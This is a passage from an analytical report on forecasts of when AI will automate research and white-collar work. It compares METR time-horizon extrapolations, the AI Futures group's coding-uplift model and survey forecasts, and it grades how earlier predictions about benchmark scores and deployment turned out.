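| Lifland and colleagues | AI able to automate all white-collar work | None given | Models and judgement | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
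| OpenAI | An AI researcher | None given | Company target | March 2028 |
| Superforecasters | Eight-hour tasks | 80% | Survey | 2028 |
| AI experts | Eight-hour tasks | 80% | Survey | 2030 |
| Kwa | 99% of AI research automated | None given | Simple model | About 2032 |
| Metaculus users | First general AI system | Set by several tests | Combined user forecasts, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Karpathy | Agents that work like employees | None given | Judgement, partly from self-driving cars | About 2035 |
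| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformed economy | Depends on the use | History of earlier technologies | Decades |

Ord and Naam are missing from the table because they mainly argue that other people's trends will slow down or don't describe real work.

### Dates for different events

Many of these forecasts are compatible. An AI company can use an AI researcher whose experiments fail one time in ten, because the company can rerun them and doesn't need outside customers to trust the system. The invoice company needs an agent that fails far less often, but that agent needs no scientific talent. An AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 while most firms still have clerks checking invoices in 2032. Invoice agents could also come first, since a carefully tested one doesn't require AI that can do everything.

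Metaculus forecasts depend heavily on how general AI is defined. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028, four years before the general system in the table. The general system must also have robotic skills, such as assembling a model car from instructions. Office work doesn't require those skills, so most of the difference between the two dates shouldn't matter to an office employer.

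The forecast date for automating all white-collar work looks like the closest match to broad autonomous use, but it concerns only what AI will be able to do, and employers would still have to adopt AI.

Some forecasts also assume that nobody slows down on purpose. The AI Futures group was inconsistent about this until August 2026, when it decided that all its dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. OpenAI has since paused training for safety reasons. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Anthropic's call for a voluntary slowdown, but Nvidia's chief executive and President Trump did not. Someone who agrees with the group about the technology but expects further pauses would predict later dates.

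### How the AI Futures group gets its dates

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains why its authors no longer rely mainly on METR's time horizon. They were using it to forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They don't know what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about how much the trend will bend upwards, which greatly changes the forecast date.

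They now prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers at AI companies. Their simplest model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months to wait = d × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo estimated that the present uplift (U) was 2, that an Automated Coder would exist once uplift reached 20 (U*), and that uplift minus one was doubling every 5 months (d). These estimates give a wait of 21 months, until May 2028.

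The estimate of present uplift is the least certain of these. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, and a survey of Anthropic's staff in which the geometric mean of the answers was 4. Only the uplift estimate varies in the table.

| Source of the present uplift | Uplift | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study, low end | 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| METR's study, high end | 1.2 | May 2029 |
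| Kokotajlo | 2 | May 2028 |
| Anthropic's staff | 4 | September 2027 |

METR thought its result was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff may have exaggerated. The true figure is probably in between, but the range is still more than two and a half years wide, entirely because of uncertainty about the present.

The November forecast depends on a similar number. If the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, then AI has sped progress up by 2⁰·⁸, or about 1.7 times, which is also the figure Lifland and colleagues use. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. At the low end of METR's range, where total progress is 1.3 times as fast, the same calculation gives about 1.2, which is within the range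 Greenblatt had expected for this year. If Tadepalli is right that AI's share is below half, then AI has sped progress up by less than about 1.4 times, even if the overall pace has doubled.

The group's simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. The group also ran its full model many times and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. That date deserves less weight than the others because few runs matched, the model had just made a bad prediction, and the group hasn't worked out why.

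Agreement between the methods is also weaker support than it looks. In August, Kokotajlo took the agreement of three methods as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but the newer methods share much of their evidence. Most of them start from METR's estimate, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads. In a similar extrapolation quoted by thezvi, Todd projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This projection also uses Anthropic's figures for how much research Claude leads, so it isn't independent confirmation.

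The group's main extrapolation tracks research taste, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth trying. In early results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. But ten days after the November forecast, METR reported that none of the evaluation designs it got from public models were useful. Anthropic's internal models may be better, but METR's test seems closer to a researcher's job than P-Zero's tasks do. A forecaster who trusts P-Zero's result more than METR's will expect automated research much sooner.

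### How far each premise moves a date

*METR Time Horizons* argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI saturates METR's and Epoch's benchmarks without reaching human-level ability in general, the fast trend is temporary, or human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s. Forecasters disagree mostly because they accept different possibilities from this list.

METR projected in March 2025 that an agent would complete half of month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. The time horizon has grown faster since then. If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches 167 hours, about one month of work, in May 2027. The first row of the table shows this calculation. Each of the next four rows changes one premise, and the last row changes three.

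| Change | Date for month-long tasks |
|---|---|
| None | May 2027 |
| The doubling time returns to seven months | March 2028 |
| Agents must succeed 80% of the time | February 2028 |
| Agents must succeed 99% of the time | About January 2030 |
| The tasks are real assignments at OpenAI | November 2028 |
| Real assignments, 80% success and a seven-month doubling time | March 2032 |

The 80% row starts from METR's figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, a little below Naam's 4 hours. The 99% row uses the curve that predicted best in METR's comparison of fitting methods, extended far beyond the data. The last two rows start from the horizons calculated earlier from OpenAI's success rates. None of the dates is precise, but someone can accept nearly all of METR's evidence and still arrive at a date five years later than the one in the first row.

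The AI Futures group assumes that the trend will continue or speed up. Ord and *METR Time Horizons* cast doubt on this because both attribute much of the recent growth to a source that will run short. METR's study of Anthropic provides evidence against an immediate slowdown, but little about what happens after 2027.

Marcus and Karpathy doubt that results at a 50% success rate are much help in predicting near-certain success. In the table, the assumed link between the two matters more than the doubling time, and it has the least data behind it. The AI Futures group can largely set this link aside in its own forecast because failed attempts are acceptable in software research, but a forecast about unsupervised payments has to account for it.

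Naam accepts that benchmark performance is improving exponentially but rejects drawing conclusions about real work from test results. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made an earlier version of this objection. It argued that METR's original study didn't show that AI would replace most remote workers within five years, and that the study was even evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

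Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that deployment follows capability quickly, because they think organisations must first change how they work and, for risky uses, wait for evidence of safety. The table omits this delay because nobody has measured it for unsupervised agents. A ten-year delay would matter more than anything the table lists.

Agents may not need very long horizons to complete long projects. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) notes that long projects are easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't share the work of fixing one small bug, but a month of software work often consists of separate pieces. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could act as managers and divide projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

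The word "consistently" matters because a six-month project contains about a dozen 80-hour tasks. If every task has to succeed and nobody repairs the failures, agents that succeed at 80% of tasks would finish about 7% of such projects, and agents that succeed at 99% would finish about 89%. Dividing a project into shorter tasks therefore lets agents work with shorter time horizons, but they have to be more reliable on each task.

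### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasts of scores for 2025 were more often too high than too low. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled seeing fairly strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant a 50% horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. Growth was still about 50% faster than the historical rate, and agents passed eight hours by the following February. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for well-tuned agents on SWE-bench Verified was also a few points too high.

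*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described month by month how AI might develop, has the best-documented forecasting record. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%. The original figure also depended on the averaging method, as giving equal weight to each prediction instead of each category produced a mean of 75%.

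*Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by one of the scenario's co-authors, suggests reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team therefore thought slower progress was more likely than not, so progress that falls behind the scenario doesn't show that they were too optimistic. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year, though their medians were later.

Forecasts of scores have been too low in 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. METR had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative and expected more than 100 hours by December. The horizon reported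 for GPT-6 Astra in November, about a working week, is well above her January median but below her March figure, although it comes from a different set of tasks.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected the best 80% time horizon to be about 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR's figure for Mythos was already 3 hours 6 minutes in May. If horizons double every four months, they would reach the panel's forecast about two weeks after that. The same burst of progress early in the year surprised both the panel and Cotra, so their errors are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

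Forecasters also misjudged how inputs and abilities are connected. Cotra's older forecast of transformative AI was based on compute. In a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 3.7-fold and 243-fold. She had taken the 30% figure mainly from one paper on image recognition.

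*METR Time Horizons* made a similar mistake in the same direction. In early 2026, it guessed that AI would double the pace of research at AI companies in early 2028, once horizons reached about six months. If METR is right about Anthropic, something close to that had happened there by October 2026, when the longest reported horizon was about a week.

### Whether forecasts of deployment were too high

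Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the forecast usually cited as over-optimistic about deployment. In January 2025, he wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Companies did put agents to work in 2025, but Pan and colleagues found most of them closely supervised, and the Federal Reserve study found little use of AI at most firms. On a generous reading, the first half of the prediction came true, but there is little evidence for the second. The forecast is hard to count as a clear miss because Altman said only that this "may" happen.

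In spring 2025, some people on social media predicted that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks longer than an hour. Marcus rejected this in *The latest AI scaling graph*. He seems to have been right, since agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour assignments at OpenAI without intervention in March 2026. However, an agent can do a reasonable job and still need some help.

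The record of *AI 2027* gives mixed evidence on whether practical usefulness lags behind benchmark scores. According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, uplift in the group's first grading was only 17% of the predicted value, which suggested that benchmark scores had risen faster than usefulness. The group later explained that part of the shortfall came from lowering its estimate of the starting uplift. By November, it believed that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is correct, anyone who had cited the 17% as proof that usefulness lags would have had to reverse that conclusion within nine months.

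Revenue was at 80% of the scenario's prediction in the first grading and has since overtaken the prediction. According to Todd, revenue at the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has been growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Customers have therefore paid for AI sooner than even a deliberately fast scenario predicted. They pay for both supervised and unsupervised use, so the revenue doesn't show that agents work alone.

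There is moderate evidence that forecasters underestimated scores in 2026, and weak evidence that they overestimated deployment. The evidence on deployment is a hedged sentence, a social-media claim and an estimate that the group has since reversed, and revenue provides some evidence that they underestimated it. Forecasters may have been too optimistic about unsupervised work in particular, but very few made predictions about it that anyone could check.
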